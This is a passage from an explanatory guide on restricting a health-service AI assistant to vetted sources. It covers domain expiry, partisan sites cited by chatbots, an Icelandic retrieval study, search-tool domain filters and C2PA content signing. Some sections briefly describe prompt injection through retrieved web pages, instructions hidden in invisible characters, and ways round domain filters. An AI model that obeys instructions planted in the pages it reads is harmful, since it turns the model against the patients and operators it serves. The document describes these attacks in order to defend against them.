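A whole domain can also lapse. Owners rent domain names for a fixed period, and if they do not renew, anyone can register the name. Existing links and lists that use the name will then lead to the new owner's site.

Some certificate authorities made this mistake with .mobi, a web address ending meant for mobile phones. They confirmed who controlled a domain through WHOIS, a public lookup service for domain owners' contact details. They emailed a link to the owner's listed address and issued the certificate once somebody clicked it. Each ending has its own WHOIS server. The one for .mobi had moved to a new address some years earlier, and its operators let the old server's domain expire in December 2023.

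watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024) tells how security researchers bought the expired domain and set up their own WHOIS server on 30 August 2024. They wanted to see whether anything still used the old address. By 4 September more than 135,000 systems had sent 2.5 million queries, including mail servers belonging to governments and armed forces. The researchers then asked GlobalSign, a large certificate authority, for a certificate for microsoft.mobi. GlobalSign's system queried their server and offered to send the confirmation link to an email address that they had chosen. They stopped there and did not obtain a certificate. Another authority, Entrust, appeared to be using the correct server.

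The problem arose because GlobalSign kept its own list of WHOIS servers and had no process for updating it when the official list changed, according to the authority's incident report, *GlobalSign* (Bonjean, 2024). It kept its own list so that it could immediately support new endings launched by a sister company. It learned of the problem on 9 September, when the news site Ars Technica asked for comment, and blocked certificates for .mobi about five hours later. It found no wrongly issued .mobi certificates. But when it checked the rest of its list, it found other discrepancies, and by 13 September it had revoked 264 certificates across 14 endings because it could no longer rely on the checks behind them.

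The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC080v3* (2024) then barred certificate authorities from using stored WHOIS server details more than 48 hours old, starting 15 January 2025. From 15 July 2025, it also barred them from issuing certificates based on an email, letter or phone call to the registered contact. No member voted against the ballot.

An allowlist can go out of date in the same way. When the health service adds a hospital's domain, it judges that the domain belongs to the hospital, and software relies on that judgement for as long as the entry stays on the list. If the hospital merges with another, moves to a new domain and lets the old one lapse, the entry will admit whoever buys the old name. The 48-hour rule suggests the remedy, which is to store the date of each ownership check with the entry and have software repeat the check often. Software can watch for a registration that is about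 to expire, a change of registered owner, or a subdomain that points to an outside service the hospital no longer uses. But GlobalSign also concluded that the official list of WHOIS servers was not fully reliable, because nobody forces the operators to keep their entries current. A person should therefore confirm any change of owner with the hospital, using contact details from another source.

### Sites that hide who runs them

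The checks so far assume that the site's owner is honest and the threat comes from outsiders, but some owners publish misleading text deliberately. Mochizuki and Noguchi mention Doppelganger, a Russian influence operation that created more than 700 fake news sites by copying the designs of real media. Other sites serve a political group but look like ordinary local news, without copying any particular newspaper.

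Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning partisan news sites, and published the results in Politico. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and has faced political pressure over its ratings. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 per cent of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 per cent of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8 per cent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 per cent. Claude cited them in 50 per cent.

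These percentages are based on 24 answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a chatbot's score by about four points. The prompts concerned sites that NewsGuard had already chosen, so the results cannot show how often ordinary voters would encounter those sites. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But the finding that almost no answer disclosed a site's politics does not depend on small differences between chatbots.

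In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that ChatGPT cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon when asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. The site called its articles news, but it had published only 16, all about one Democratic candidate. It was one of ten such sites, each promoting a single candidate, and NPR could not find out who ran them. Google's products did not promote the sites.

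An assistant's sources can also change quickly. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quoted a Washington Post test of the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man had built with AI. ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its answers to election questions and Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude at first used established voter guides from non-profit groups, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well. An assistant with a fixed allowlist would not start citing such a site unless someone had put it on the list.

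A company that sells joint supplements could set up a site that resembles a patients' charity and fill it with accurate articles, plus a few that recommend its product. The site would have a valid certificate, no comments section and a secure publishing system. A reviewer would discover the problem only by asking who owns and pays for the site, and would have to find the answer elsewhere, for example in an official register of charities or companies. A narrow range of subjects can also be a warning, as with the Kalamazoo Beacon's focus on a single candidate.

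### Reviewing the arthritis charity

Suppose the health service reviews the arthritis charity before listing it. The table shows what the reviewer checks, what they might find and what they would decide.

| Check | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and funds the site? | The charity's name and number match the official register. A drug maker provides a fifth of its income, and its accounts disclose this. | Accept, but not for comparisons between medicines |
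| Who can publish or edit? | Eight staff write the articles. Anyone can post on the forum or comment below an article. | Accept articles, and leave out the forum and comments |
| Who can upload files? | Members can upload event posters, which the site stores in its /files/ folder. | Leave out /files/ |
| Which subdomains exist? | One, made for a 2019 fundraising run, still points to a hosting service that the charity no longer pays for. | Accept only the main site, and warn the charity |
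| When does the domain expire? | In five months, with automatic renewal switched on. | Accept, and have software check the registration every day |
| Where does the text come from? | Staff wrote most of it, but 30 pages repeat the regulator's leaflets, some in old versions. | Leave out the copies, and use the regulator's own pages |
| Is the advice right? | A pharmacist reads all 120 remaining pages and finds two mistakes. | Accept once the charity has corrected them |

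Most of the problems can be solved by making the entry narrower. But if the reviewer could not establish who ran the site, no choice of folders would make it safe to list. A narrower entry only partly solves the problem of the drug maker's funding. The charity may write fair advice about travelling with injections, and the health service can use that while getting its comparisons of medicines from a source with less at stake.

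The last check is the only one that concerns truth, and narrow scopes make it easier too. At five minutes a page, a pharmacist can read 120 pages in ten hours. Nobody could read all of a large hospital's site, so a reviewer would have to take a sample. If 14 per cent of the pages contained a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident that fewer than 1 per cent of pages were dangerous, the reviewer would have to read about 300 and find no dangerous mistakes.

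The review also starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. Software can repeat the checks on the domain and its subdomains every day and flag any page whose text has changed since the pharmacist read it. A person has to recheck ownership and funding, and can do so at the entry's yearly renewal.

If each review takes two working days, the health service needs 80 days to cover its 40 sites, or about four months' work for one person. It makes sense to review the sites that can affect the most answers first, starting with the regulator's.

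## Enforcing the list and handling questions it cannot answer

Once the health service has reviewed its sources, it has to make the assistant use only those. It can write the list into the prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each question, and rely on the model to comply. It can enter the list in the search tool's settings, so that software drops results from other sites. Or it can switch off web search and give the model only documents that staff have vetted. A stricter method leaves more questions that the assistant cannot answer.

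### A test at the University of Iceland

The university runs Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent website that answers the public's questions about the European Union. Iceland was due to vote in August 2026 on whether to resume talks on joining the EU, and the site was preparing to relaunch with an AI assistant. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the assistant. One answered from about 670 articles that experts had written for the site between 2011 and 2013. The other searched the open web and was prompted to prefer a list of trusted domains. Both used Google's Gemini models.

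The researchers used AI to generate 287 questions from material in the referendum debate, and put each question to both versions. Five social science students with a background in European affairs, whom the study calls experts, marked the answers on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer was accurate and addressed the question. They separately flagged any cited source they judged unfit. They made 551 evaluations of 449 answers.

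Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they read (35 per cent) and in 16 of the 262 answers from the collection (6 per cent). These figures are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag a collection article only as out of date, since editors had already approved it. Reviewers could also see which version produced each answer. The study therefore cannot show how much more trustworthy the collection was.

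The 35 per cent is still informative on its own, but it is a share of answers. Each web answer cited nearly six sources on average, so reviewers flagged only about 10 per cent of the citations. Most flags came from one reviewer. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six answers, too few to tell how well they agreed.

Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Reviewers most often complained that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or was a second-hand report when the original was available. Vísir, a mainstream news portal, received eight flags, and all those for untrustworthiness concerned opinion pieces by members of the public, which Vísir publishes in a separate section. Listing only Vísir's news pages, rather than the whole site, would exclude those pieces.

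Weak sources were hard to spot from the answers themselves. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90 per cent against 93), and reviewers found no significant difference in how well they read. Reviewers did judge the sources relevant in only 33 per cent of the flagged answers, against 81 per cent of the rest, but this gap is almost true by definition because irrelevance was one of the reasons for a flag. They also judged 47 per cent of the flagged answers publishable with minor edits, against 81 per cent of the rest. A health service that checks only whether answers sound right would miss much of the problem.

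The web version answered the question in 91.5 per cent of evaluations, against 48.5 per cent for the collection. Some answers were evaluated by more than one reviewer. Reviewers read both versions for 179 questions, of which the web version answered 82 that the collection did not, and the collection answered 8 that the web version did not. Nobody had updated the collection since 2013, and the debate had developed since then.

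Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers thought 87 per cent of those from the collection were publishable with minor edits, against 72 per cent of those from the web. Accuracy was similar (89 and 85 per cent). The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because the two versions answered different sets of questions.

### What a list in the prompt achieves

The researchers also put all 287 questions to the web version twice more, once with the trusted domains in its prompt and once without. Without the list, 12 per cent of 1,330 citations went to listed domains. With it, 21 per cent of 1,183 did. The prompt still let the model use other reputable sources for material that the listed ones did not cover, as long as the model said so. A flat prohibition might work better, but the study did not test one.

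Something other than the list had a larger effect on which outlets the assistant cited. The site's own version never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, in its answers to the 287 questions. RÚV was not on the trusted list. The site's version cited Útvarp Saga, a radio station opposed to EU membership, in 30 answers, and overall it leaned towards outlets with right-leaning audiences. In the prompt test, RÚV received 50 citations and Útvarp Saga 10, with or without the list, and the political lean disappeared.

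Both runs used the same model, questions and search software, with almost the same prompt. They took place a few days apart, and the prompt test required the model to return its citations as structured data instead of listing them below the answer. The researchers cannot say which difference mattered. For the health service, a clean test of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if nobody has changed the prompt.

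Sometimes a prompt has no effect. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *"Latest" Web Search Tool Ignoring System Prompt Entirely*, a reply confirmed that the new search tool was ignoring developers' system prompts in some configurations, so a list of approved sites in those prompts would not have restricted its searches.

Relying on the model to enforce the list is also a security risk, because a web page can contain text written to look like instructions, and the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) therefore argues that safety rules belong in ordinary code that the model cannot override, and that an agent should have network access only to the domains it needs.

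### How the search filters work

Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers attach a list of domains to a search request, and the companies' software applies it. The rules are easy to misread, and several mistakes produce no error.

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat subdomains as part of a listed domain. If the health service lists the arthritis charity's main domain, it also admits the fundraising site that the charity abandoned in 2019. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the service can avoid this by listing a single subdomain, such as the one beginning "www", which admits only that subdomain. It cannot list the main domain and block the fundraising site, because Anthropic rejects any request with both an allowed list and a blocked list. The sample code in OpenAI's *Web search* uses both.

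Limits to one section of a site are less dependable. They work in Anthropic's search tool but not in its fetch tool, which retrieves the full text of a page. In the fetch tool, an entry that includes a folder never matches any address, so an allowed-list entry for the charity's articles stops Claude from opening them, and a blocked-list entry for the charity's forum blocks nothing. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's documentation for the fetch tool listed folders as supported, so older configurations may well contain such entries.

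If the articles won't open, a developer may list the whole domain for fetching, which lets the forum back in. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, but a patient could paste a forum link, or a search result could contain one. If the page limits matter, the health service should switch the fetch tool off, or fetch pages with its own code and check the full address each time.

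OpenAI's filter takes domain names, up to 100 per list, so a service using it would have to enforce folder limits itself after the search. Anthropic gives no maximum but warns that a long list can make the request too large and cause the search to fail. Forty sources are well within either company's limits, but listing three folders for each would give the health service 120 entries.

OpenAI's filters work only with its current search tool, not with its earlier preview tool or its older Chat Completions interface. In its newer Agents API, a developer who forgets to include the list opens the search to the whole web without getting an error message. The health service's software should therefore refuse to send any search request that lacks a list. Anthropic has offered a further safeguard, a list that an administrator sets for the whole organisation. According to a 2025 version of its documentation,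 individual requests can narrow that list but not widen it.

Other tools can also bypass a filter. Anthropic's *Tools* describes a service for running agents in which search, fetch and a command shell are on by default. Search and fetch each take their own list, so a list on search alone leaves fetch unrestricted. A shell with internet access could download pages without using either tool. It is safer to start with every tool off and turn on only what the assistant needs.

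Developers using OpenAI's tool can also choose between live pages and copies stored by OpenAI. Live access is the default, and the old preview tool uses it even if a developer asks for stored pages. With live access, a regulator's corrected dose reaches patients at once, but so does text that an intruder planted five minutes ago. Stored copies delay both. Anthropic's fetch tool stores copies automatically, so it may return an old version of a page.

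### Checking that the filter holds

Even a correctly written filter may let blocked sites through. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reported that blocked domains appeared among the retrieved sources in 13 of 213 tests. In other runs the number was 5 or 65. Another user could not reproduce the problem, and the original poster did not see it again in two or three later runs. The second user did confirm that OpenAI's published Python software omitted the blocked-domains setting from its definitions, although OpenAI's servers accepted it. One user's tests are weak evidence of a general fault, but they show that a filter can appear to fail intermittently, so a single successful search is little evidence that it works.

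*Friction*, one developer's notes on testing these tools, reports an obvious failure: OpenAI's current search tool rejected filters with an error on two models. An error is safer than results from outside the list, unless the health service's software responds by repeating the search without the filter.

The health service could run the following tests before launch.

| What to test | How | What should happen |
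|---|---|---|
| Unlisted sites | Ask 300 questions that unlisted sites answer best, and read every address the tool retrieved | Every address is on the list |
| Subdomains and folders | Ask for something found only on the charity's forum or its old fundraising site | The tool returns neither |
| Pasted links | Paste in the address of an unlisted page and ask for a summary | The tool refuses to open it |
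| Redirects | On a listed test site, set up a page that forwards visitors to an unlisted one, and ask the assistant to open it | The tool stops, or reports the final address so that the service can reject it |
| Lookalike characters | Check the list for unusual characters, then paste in a listed address with one letter swapped for its Cyrillic double | The list contains none, and the tool refuses the address |
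| A missing or faulty list | Delete the list, then try one with a badly written entry | The service's software does not search |

A service should check the retrieved addresses as well as the citations, because a model can read a page without citing it. OpenAI provides a field listing every address the model consulted. Anthropic returns its search results by default, but one setting leaves some of them out of the response, so a service that runs this check should not use it.

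A tool may report a redirect link instead of the address the text came from. The Icelandic researchers had to follow the redirect links from their search tool before they could tell which sites the model had cited.

An attacker can use lookalike characters to get past a blocked list, because a Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but makes a different domain name. An allowed list is at risk if somebody copies a lookalike address into it from an email, because the entry will look correct to reviewers.

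If 300 searches produce no leak, the service can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, leaks would still affect 100 questions a day if the service handled 10,000. The forum user's results varied so much between runs that the service should also repeat the test on different days and after any change of model, tool or output format.

The health service's own software can also check every retrieved address in normal use. But when the provider runs the search, the model has read the text before the service sees the address. The check can then stop the answer from reaching the patient only if the software holds the answer back until the check has finished.

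### When the listed sources have no answer

A stricter list leaves more questions without an answer, and the designers have to decide how the assistant handles them. When a system cannot complete a check, it can fail closed, which means stopping, or fail open, which means carrying on, as browsers generally do when they cannot find out whether a certificate has been revoked. An assistant can fail open without anybody choosing it, if a search finds nothing and the model answers from its training instead. The patient then gets advice that did not come from a listed source, perhaps in the same confident tone as the rest.

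The simplest alternative is for the assistant to decline, saying that its sources do not cover the question. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for Amazon's search service for AI models, describes this as the normal behaviour when results do not support an answer. In Iceland, the prompt for the closed collection told the model to say if the articles were not enough to answer the question, and 87 per cent of the answers that failed to address the question carried such a disclaimer. The model followed this instruction much better than it followed the list of trusted domains, probably because it only had to compare a question with passages it had already been given.

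A patient who gets no answer may turn to a general chatbot or a web search for unvetted information, and the health service will not see this in its own records. A refusal should at least include a next step, such as asking a pharmacist or, for a possible overdose, calling an emergency number.

**The assistant can search beyond the list and label the result**, telling the patient that the health service has not checked the sources. The label has to be blunt, given how few people understood the browser padlock. The sources may also be worse than average, because there is often little good material on questions that 40 good medical sites do not cover. According to research cited by Einarsson and colleagues, such gaps are why chatbots have repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of sites.

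The wider search's results will depend on the provider. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that search engines built for AI systems typically return fewer than 30 results, often from a few favoured domains that differ between platforms. Searching a second, looser list, such as foreign regulators and university hospitals, would be safer than searching the whole web.

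A system can also fall back to narrower access rather than wider. When an account lacks permission to open live pages, AWS has the model continue with search results and stored pages and report the limitation.

**Passing the question to a pharmacist** can produce a better answer than either of the other options, but not for many people. At five minutes each, 5,150 questions a day would take about 430 hours, the full working time of 57 pharmacists.

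### The study's rates on 10,000 questions

The 5,150 comes from applying the Icelandic results to the assistant's 10,000 daily questions (an illustrative number). The calculation assumes that rates from a study of EU politics in Icelandic carry over to medicines. They may well not, because good medical pages are plentiful and a regulator keeps its leaflets more current than a collection last updated in 2013. The calculation also assumes that the web does as well on the questions the collection cannot answer as on all the others. A flag means only that a reviewer thought a source unfit, so the advice in the answer may still have been correct.

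| Approach | Questions sent to the web | Answers with a flagged web source | Questions still without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search for everything | 10,000 | 3,480 | 850 |
| Closed collection only | 0 | 0 | 5,150 |
| Collection, then the web if it has no answer | 5,150 | 1,790 | 440 |
| Collection, then the web if the answer carries a disclaimer | 7,000 | 2,430 | 1,260 |

Searching the collection before the web roughly halves the number of answers with a flagged web source, from 3,480 to 1,790. But some answers from the collection will rely on out-of-date articles, perhaps 610 a day at the study's rate of 6 per cent.

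The third row depends on software that always detects when the collection has failed to answer a question. In the study, human reviewers made that judgement. The obvious automatic signal is the model's own disclaimer, but disclaimers appeared in 70 per cent of all the collection's answers, including many that reviewers thought did answer the question. Software that relied on them would send 7,000 questions to the web. It would also miss the 13 per cent of failures that had no disclaimer, so about 670 patients a day would get an answer that did not address their question, with no warning. The health service should therefore measure how well its software recognises failed answers before it relies on the lower figure.

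The table has no row for a hard filter on live search because the study did not test one. Limiting search to 40 well-chosen domains would probably fall between the open web and the closed collection on both coverage and trust.

The health service could send unanswered questions about doses, interactions and pregnancy to a pharmacist, and search more widely for answers about daily life with a condition. If the first group made up a tenth of the 5,150 unanswered questions a day, pharmacists would have 515 to answer, or about six people's work. About 1,610 of the remaining answers would have a flagged web source.

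Adding good material to the collection helps more than any rule for handling its gaps. Einarsson and colleagues recommend it because the collection's low scores came from gaps in its coverage, not from the model's writing. They are warier of restricting a public service to an approved list, which concentrates editorial power in whoever keeps it. At their rates, for each extra percentage point of questions the collection can answer, 100 fewer questions a day go to the open web and about 35 fewer answers have a flagged source. The assistant's record of unanswered questions shows which subjects to add. If 300 of them each day were about the same new weight-loss injection, one leaflet from the regulator might answer most of them.

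## Checking signed provenance on retrieved content

Before the health service adds a regulator's leaflet to its collection, it needs to know that the regulator issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. The certificate for the regulator's website cannot show this for a copy obtained elsewhere, or for a file that an intruder has replaced on the site itself. If the regulator signed each leaflet with a key kept off its web server, the service could check the file in both cases.

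The C2PA standard provides such signatures in records called Content Credentials. Camera makers and image generators adopted it early, so most evidence about how it works in practice comes from images.

### What a credential contains

Suppose the regulator publishes its warfarin leaflet as a PDF, and its publishing software attaches a credential. The software first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file and its history. C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard assertions in a guide to its standard, and publishers can add their own. Every credential must include an assertion that lists what happened to the file, with entries such as "created" or "edited". It must also include a hard binding, which ties the record to this file.

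The hard binding contains a hash, a short value that software computes from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so if somebody changed a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, the leaflet would no longer match its record. The record usually sits inside the file and cannot contain a hash of itself, so the software leaves the record out of the calculation. Version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026) uses the term "exclusion ranges" for the parts left out.

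Next, the software lists the assertions in a single structure, called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. It attaches a certificate in the same format as a website's, so anyone can verify the signature and see whom the certificate names.

Certificates expire, so the software can ask an outside time-stamping authority for a signed statement of the current time that covers the finished signature. Years later, a checker can use the time-stamp to confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Without a time-stamp, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires. The software can also ask the certificate authority whether it has revoked the certificate, and store the answer in the record.

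To check signed content, software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and follows the certificate up to an authority on the C2PA Trust List, which serves the same purpose as a browser's root store. A second list covers time-stamping authorities.

The coalition also runs a conformance programme for certificate authorities and makers of signing and checking software. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they meet the rules, and the coalition publishes a list of those it accepts. The programme opened in June 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*.

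Critics question how much a place on that list is worth. The coalition presents the programme as a way to hold companies accountable, and its guide mentions third-party testing. But Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) reported in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that certification relied largely on companies' own statements and that nobody examined the products' behaviour or source code. The team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the firm Hacker Factor. They analysed version 0.1 of the programme, so later versions may be stricter.

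### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the protected part of a file has not changed since somebody signed it with a particular key. It does not prove that the contents are true, as the coalition's guide explicitly states. *Beyond the Document* (2026) makes the same point about documents that AI agents use to answer questions. A credential cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes, so an editing history may be accurate but incomplete.

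The signature also may not identify the publisher. Since version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, the core rules have covered the product or service that signs, not the person or organisation behind it. A publisher can optionally add its identity in a separate assertion. A credential on the warfarin leaflet might therefore prove only that a certain publishing program produced the file, and a company selling joint supplements may use the same program.

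*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites recent security analyses that describe attackers who strip a credential from a file and re-sign it with altered statements. The new signature can be valid, but it comes from a different signer, so software that reports only "valid signature" would miss the change.

The health service can deal with this by keeping its own list of signers. In its security notes, C2PA allows software that checks files from a fixed set of sources to accept trust anchors for those sources alone. The service would record which key each of its 40 sources uses, and accept the regulator's key only on the regulator's leaflets. If it relied on the general trust list instead, any authority on that list could certify a signer whose files the assistant would accept, which is the weakness DigiNotar exposed.

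The signed hash may not cover the whole file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts a photo's location in an exclusion range, which the hash skips, so that people can remove the location later for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one such photo, and an approved checker displayed the false location without a warning. The service's software should therefore give the model only text that the hash covers.

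A signature remains valid after the advice it covers has changed. Suppose a regulator signed one warfarin leaflet in 2023 and a corrected one in 2026. If someone copies the 2023 leaflet to another site, or an intruder puts it back on the regulator's own site, its signature will still verify. To detect this, the retrieval service needs a list of current versions from the regulator, preferably signed and dated.

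### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software for its Z6III camera that could attach a C2PA credential to each photograph. Photographers applied for a certificate through Nikon's online service and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon (2025) aimed the feature mainly at media organisations and said it would let users prove that they had taken a photo with a Nikon camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes the feature as technically a beta version.

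Within a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way round it, which he described in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The camera can blend several exposures into one picture, and the user can choose an existing file on the memory card as the first exposure. Horshack chose a file from a second Z6III that had no certificate and combined it with a black frame, which he shot with the lens cap on. The camera gave the resulting copy of the other camera's picture a valid credential, and the main public checking site accepted it. Horshack did this without breaking the cryptography.

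Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. In a notice that appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), the company said it had identified an issue and was working on a fix. The suspension stopped new photographers from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not synchronise it with Nikon's servers.

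Horshack's first signed image was a photo of a graphic he had made. Later in September he wrote software that put any digital picture into Nikon's file format, and got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. By then Nikon had decided to invalidate every certificate it had issued between the feature's launch and its suspension, as it told registered users in an email that Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces in full. Users could no longer rely on the credentials in their photos as proof of origin. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their credentials too, much as DigiNotar's legitimate customers lost their certificates.

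Nikon also switched off its own checking service for all its cameras, according to heise online's *Photo news*. But other sites still accepted Horshack's images because they did not check whether Nikon had revoked the certificate. The coalition's software could do this, but the available tools had the check switched off by default, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explained. The images failed when somebody forced the check. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to change the default.

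Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the certificate's revocation to November 2025, later ran one of the images through two approved checkers. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, a tool named Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The C2PA rules deliberately make checking for revocation optional, because asking a certificate authority about a certificate can reveal what somebody is looking at. The researchers consider this a poor tradeoff and propose more private ways of checking, like those browsers use.

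The practical harm was probably small because, as heise online's columnist pointed out, hardly anybody used the system yet. For the health service, the more useful lesson is about what a signing tool will sign. If the regulator's publishing system automatically signs whatever a staff account uploads, an intruder with one stolen password can get a genuine signature on a false dose, just as the attacker with a Comodo partner's password got genuine certificates. Before relying on a source's signatures, a reviewer should ask who or what must approve a document before the system signs it. Approval by a named pharmacist with a separate login makes the signature much better evidence than automatic approval does.

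### The old trust list and the new one

Until the conformance programme existed, C2PA used an interim trust list to decide whose credentials its public checking site showed as trusted. On 1 January 2026 it froze that list, so nobody can add or update an entry. C2PA says the official list that replaces it has stricter security, a published policy for certificate authorities and better accountability.

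Certificates from the interim list remain usable until they expire. Anything signed while such a certificate was valid will always count as valid "against the legacy trust model". The coalition encourages software makers to show users which of the two lists a credential relies on.

The case for this rule is strong when a certificate has only expired, because expiry is routine and isn't evidence of a problem with the key. A leaflet can stay in force for ten years, far longer than a certificate should last. If its signature lapsed with the certificate, the signature would be worthless for most of that time. This already happens to some files. Golaszewski and colleagues examined an image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State, the state's chief election officer. The image passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. US law requires officials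 to keep election records for 22 months.

The rule is harder to defend when somebody has misused the key, because its protection depends on the time-stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found that they could replace a time-stamp without checkers detecting the change. The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp, so anyone can remove it and attach another. The checkers displayed the altered date as the original.

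An honest time-stamping authority vouches only for the current time, so replacing a stamp makes an old file look newer. To pass off a new forgery as an old file, an attacker with a stolen key from an expired certificate would need a dishonest authority, or checking software that ignores which authority issued the stamp. Making an old file look newer is easier, and it is dangerous for a medicines assistant because a withdrawn leaflet with a fresh date could displace the correct one. The service should take a leaflet's date from the signed text or from the regulator's list of current versions, and use the time-stamp only to judge whether the certificate was valid.

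Honest time-stamps do not help with wrongly signed material. Horshack's images had genuine signatures from a valid certificate, so a rule that checks only whether the certificate was valid at signing would accept them for ever. According to the coalition's security notes, software can validate credentials "indefinitely", even after revocation. The notes also allow an authority to apply a revocation to only some signatures, based on their time-stamps. A revocation therefore has to cover every signature from the first bad one onwards. Nikon's notice covered every certificate since the launch. If it had revoked them only from the day of its email, a signature with an earlier time-stamp could still have been accepted.

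If an intruder has tampered with the logs, as at DigiNotar, it can be hard to tell when the first bad signature was made. When a source reports a stolen key, the health service should therefore distrust everything signed with that key unless the source can show when the theft happened. It should then check the documents it still needs against the publisher's own records.

The health service has little reason to accept signers from the interim list, which is a frozen list of early adopters. It has no archive of old photographs to protect, and it can ask 40 publishers directly which keys they use. If a source still signs with an interim certificate, the service can add that key to its own list and set a date for replacing it.

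### Missing credentials

Most pages the assistant retrieves will have no credential, because signing is voluntary and ordinary handling removes the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file among the things that strip it. The book treats a credential as evidence of provenance, but does not treat a missing one as evidence either way. The coalition acknowledges that platforms, including social networks that resize pictures, routinely remove or damage credentials. Its security notes describe no protection against complete removal.

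If a picture has lost its provenance record, a hidden watermark or a fingerprint (a value computed from the picture's appearance) can lead a checker to a stored copy of the record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) covers many combinations of record, watermark and fingerprint. If a file's embedded record does not match it, but the watermark and fingerprint both lead to a stored record that does, the study classifies the file as a high-confidence match whose embedded record may have been replaced. Fingerprints usually find near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results. Near matches are no use for leaflets, because two versions may differ only in the dose.

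A missing credential is stronger evidence of forgery when the source signs more of its documents. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 documents arrive under one source's name and one is a forgery without a credential. If the source signs only 2 per cent of its documents, about 979 genuine ones also arrive without a credential, so a document without one has about a 1 in 980 chance of being forged, barely higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance before checking. If the source signs everything and 99.5 per cent of its documents arrive with the credential intact, only about five genuine ones arrive without it, and the chance of forgery rises to about 1 in 6.

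The service should expect a signature from any source that has promised to sign everything, but it should not treat unsigned pages from other sources as suspect. Without this rule, an attacker could alter a signed leaflet and delete its credential, and the assistant would accept the leaflet even though it would have rejected one with a broken signature. The service can record the promise in the source's allowlist entry, beside its subjects and pages. If a regulator promises to sign all 2,000 of its leaflets and 0.5 per cent lose their credentials by accident, staff will have ten false alarms to clear.

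Ranking signed pages above unsigned ones rewards the ability to sign, which has little to do with giving good advice. A drug maker can afford the software and staff, while a small charity whose volunteers know a great deal about living with arthritis may be unable to. A supplement company can truthfully sign its own pages whether or not their advice is good. The World Privacy Forum found that missing C2PA data can lower a file's standing in systems that use such data as a trust signal, and noted that not all creators want their identity attached to their work.

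Preferring signed text would also undo some of the protection that comes from having several sources. Suppose three sources are trusted for claims about warfarin, but only one signs its content. If the assistant always prefers signed text, nearly every answer about warfarin will depend on that source, making it a single point of failure.

### Signing text and collections

Credentials suit files better than passages of text. A PDF can carry a credential inside it, and PDFs have supported ordinary digital signatures since 2000. Plain text has no obvious place for a credential, so under C2PA's 2025 guide, publishers store it in a separate file or point to it from the web server. Version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, defines three ways to embed a credential in text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the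 PyPI page for a library that implements them. A web page can hold the credential in its code, and a structured document can hold it in a comment or in its opening lines. For plain text, the library encodes it as invisible characters, which survive copying and pasting.

Attackers can use invisible characters to hide instructions from human readers, so a careful developer removes them from retrieved text. This would also delete the credential stored in them, so the health service would have to verify the credential before cleaning the text.

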